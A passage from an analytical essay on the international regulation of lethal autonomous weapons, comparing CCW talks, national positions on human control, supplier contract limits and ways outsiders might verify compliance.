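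Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn, a lawyer who founded the advocacy group Lex International, said governments were "pushing the can down the road", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*.

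As Nakamitsu says, the new mandate doesn't rule out a treaty. But the states that blocked a negotiation in 2026 can also block a protocol in 2028, and the mandate gives them no reason to change their minds.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that using another forum would be counterproductive. South Africa, which wants negotiations, also warned against moving the talks. A treaty written without the major military powers could be stricter, but it would not bind many of the states developing these weapons.

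### American policy

American policy is more detailed than the CCW text. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires a weapon to break off or request input when it can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area. This rule is useful if the link to the operator has failed, because the weapon can't request input and has to stop. It doesn't prevent an attack on the wrong target inside the permitted area.

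Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them. The directive exempts some supervised systems, such as those that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

The Lieber Institute's article interprets "appropriate" judgement to mean that operators can intervene in and override a weapon when necessary. This interpretation is generous because a commander can also exercise judgement before launch, and the directive permits autonomous weapons that no operator supervises, as long as they pass the review.

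According to the same article, the United States opposes stricter international standards, arguing that IHL already requires human judgement where it matters, that fixed standards would handicap armies whose enemies ignore them, and that commanders and operators remain accountable in any case. The argument about enemies is the hardest to dismiss, since a drone that breaks off its attack when jammed is at a disadvantage against one that carries on. The argument about accountability has less to do with overrides, because the threat of punishment after a wrong attack doesn't give a commander a way to stop one.

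The article concludes that the flexible standard could become a formality unless the Pentagon adds safeguards such as minimum review procedures. The rewrite President Trump ordered may move the Pentagon in the opposite direction. Its deadline passed on 3 September, so the 2023 version may no longer be in force.

### Russia and China

Russia agrees that human control helps ensure compliance with IHL but says each state should choose the "forms and methods" of control. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and argues that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war.

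That could be true if the weapons are more accurate than soldiers. But Russia's position gives other states no standard to hold it to. One army could count a veto on each attack as control, another could count a target list that an officer wrote months earlier, and both would meet the requirement. If investigators are right that the drones sent to Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, nobody could have called them off. Russia could still describe the choice of area before launch as human control.

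China takes a different approach, which makes the ability to stop a weapon part of the definition. It listed five traits of lethal autonomous weapons in a 2018 working paper and applied them in 2022 to what it calls unacceptable ones:

- The weapon is lethal.
- People neither intervene nor exercise control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
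- It learns by itself and expands its abilities in ways that exceed human expectations.

The list appears to require all five, so a working off switch would be enough to take a weapon out of the category. Critics object that almost nothing meets such a definition, because no sensible army would want a weapon that it can never stop and that develops abilities nobody expected. China could therefore support a ban without giving up anything it was likely to build.

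China's description of acceptable weapons is much more demanding, because people must be able to suspend them at any time. A radar-hunting munition that accepts no commands after launch would not meet this description. It would not count as unacceptable either, because it doesn't learn new abilities. China could make its rule meaningful by banning every weapon that people can't suspend. That would go further than the December draft, which allowed a self-destruct mechanism instead.

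In September China welcomed the experts' report, including a definition that doesn't depend on whether anyone can stop the weapon. China also called for further rules within the CCW and a mandate that all parties could accept.

### European positions

European Union members agree that people must make the decisions about lethal force, but they disagree about how much control this requires and when people must exercise it, as the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) explains.

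Germany and France both support a two-tier system, which would ban weapons that can't comply with IHL and regulate the rest. In September 2025 they joined 37 other CCW parties in declaring the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Germany treats meaningful human control as a legal requirement, but says the level needed depends on the weapon and the circumstances. France would ban "fully autonomous" weapons that operate outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It would allow "partially autonomous" ones if people exercise enough control throughout their life cycle, including during programming.

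The French position could permit a munition that nobody can recall, if people had defined its task narrowly enough. German policy is less permissive, but it doesn't explicitly require an abort command either.

Britain didn't join the 2025 statement. The British government says it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any, but it defines them as weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility. Like China's definition, this makes the promise easy to keep, because no government would admit to owning such a weapon. However, Britain also says that human involvement must amount to meaningful control.

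The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research and development, funds projects involving lethal autonomous weapons only if they allow meaningful human control over lethal decisions. This condition is among the few binding European rules on the subject, because the EU's AI Act excludes military uses. It does not apply to weapons that governments fund themselves.

### A ban on targeting people

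The ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts all others. Stop Killer Robots makes a similar demand. According to Anews, the UN human rights office warned before the conference that, without a ban, autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals.

A treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people could prohibit those best suited to killing civilians on a large scale, since an attacker who wanted to use a swarm for a massacre would need drones that find people. Navies could keep the automatic guns they use against missiles. The ban would also avoid relying on software to judge whether a wounded or surrendering soldier is still a lawful target.

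A rule that lets machines attack military vehicles but not people makes more sense as a rule about recognition than as one about who may be killed, because military vehicles are easier to identify than fighters. The software can still be wrong about vehicles, since a vehicle's shape doesn't change when its crew surrender. Opponents of the rule can point out that soldiers are lawful targets and that destroying a lorry with a drone kills its driver. It may also seem strange to let a machine attack a lorry with ten soldiers inside but not one soldier standing next to it.

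The December draft went some way towards such a ban. It advised states to use autonomous weapons only against "military objects", which, read literally, rules out targeting soldiers. In September the ICRC asked for a narrower limit, to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would exclude a house that soldiers are using, because it may be an ordinary home again by the time the weapon arrives.

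A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people would be hard to enforce. A drone built to attack vehicles might need only a different target list to attack people, and its owner could load that list shortly before launch.

### Limits set by a supplier

Companies can also restrict what armies do with their products. In May 2026 the Lieber Institute described a dispute that year between the American AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract terms on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon resisted such restrictions and insisted on access for "any lawful use". Its agreement with Anthropic's rival OpenAI refers to existing policy requirements for human control.

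The difference between the two kinds of contract matters because American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. A contract that allows "any lawful use" could permit a weapon that nobody supervises, as long as it passed the Pentagon's own reviews. A contract that refers to existing policy protects human control only as well as that policy does, and the Pentagon has been under orders since June to rewrite it. If the contract adopts whatever version is in force, the Pentagon can loosen the supplier's restriction without renegotiating.

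Some people will object to a company having this power at all. Voters can't remove a chief executive the way they can remove a government, and an army can't easily replace its software during a war if a supplier withdraws. But a company knows its product's weaknesses better than the customer does, and nobody would think it odd if an aircraft manufacturer refused to certify a plane for conditions it couldn't handle.

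A supplier's refusal has limited effect when a competitor accepts the contract. It has even less effect on small drones, because the cheap computer found in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage can run without help from a large AI company. Such companies have more influence over the systems that sort intelligence and propose targets.

### What outsiders could verify

Most of these rules concern software settings, which an outsider can't see. The table sets out what evidence someone outside the army might obtain.

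| Rule | What an outsider could check | What would remain hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Timely deactivation | Whether a captured weapon has a receiver | Whether commands get through jamming, and how fast the crew reacts |
| Self-destruction or another built-in mechanism | How many dangerous weapons remain after a battle | The timer setting on weapons that exploded |
| Limits on area, duration and number of engagements | Where and when attacks happened | The limits that the commander entered |
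| No self-made changes to mission parameters | Code and stored data, if they survive | Changes made on a flight that destroyed the computer |
| American senior review | Whether the Pentagon has such a procedure | The evidence that officials considered |
| Russia's national choice of controls | Very little, since there is no common standard | How, or whether, people exercised control |
| China's definition | Whether a weapon has an off switch | Whether its owner would use it |
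| European Defence Fund condition | The design, if the fund inspects it | Changes made after the project ends |
| Ban on targeting people | Target categories in recovered software | A target list that someone deleted or replaced |
| Supplier's terms | Use on the supplier's own servers | Use on a closed military network |

The December draft provided for no inspections. States would investigate incidents through their own "internal mechanisms" and voluntarily exchange practices on legal reviews. Türkiye put on record that the final report did not require anyone to share source code or training data. According to the English transcript, France's delegate listed "verification measures" among the report's contents. This may be an interpreter's mistake, because the French word *contrôle* can mean either checking or control. In den Bosch's summary of the same report does not mention verification.

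A rule that a person must approve each attack is harder to verify than a ban on chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can visit declared factories, measure stocks and take samples. But two physically identical drones may differ only in whether a menu option requires human approval, and a soldier could change that option after the inspector left. Hardware rules would be easier to check. If a treaty required a physical separation between the targeting computer and the firing circuit, as Russell proposes for remotely piloted weapons, an inspector could open the weapon to confirm it.

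In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check after an attack whether a human had been in control, without publishing military secrets. The army would store a record of the attack, including what the operator saw and decided. It would then calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and give only the code to an international body. If someone later questioned the attack, the body could request the record and check whether it produced the same code.

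A matching code would show that nobody had edited the record since the army submitted the code. It would not prove that the army had registered every attack or that the operator had paid attention. But the times in the records would show if an operator had approved 900 attacks in an hour, one every four seconds. For a munition without a link, the record could cover only the launch and the limits people set beforehand, so an investigator could check whether those limits were reasonable but not what the munition did afterwards.

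States that refuse to share source code are unlikely to accept such a system soon. The United States has suggested that states voluntarily share how they apply IHL to these weapons, which it says would build confidence. These exchanges could at least lead armies to publish how often their overrides failed in tests, though the results would still be self-reported.
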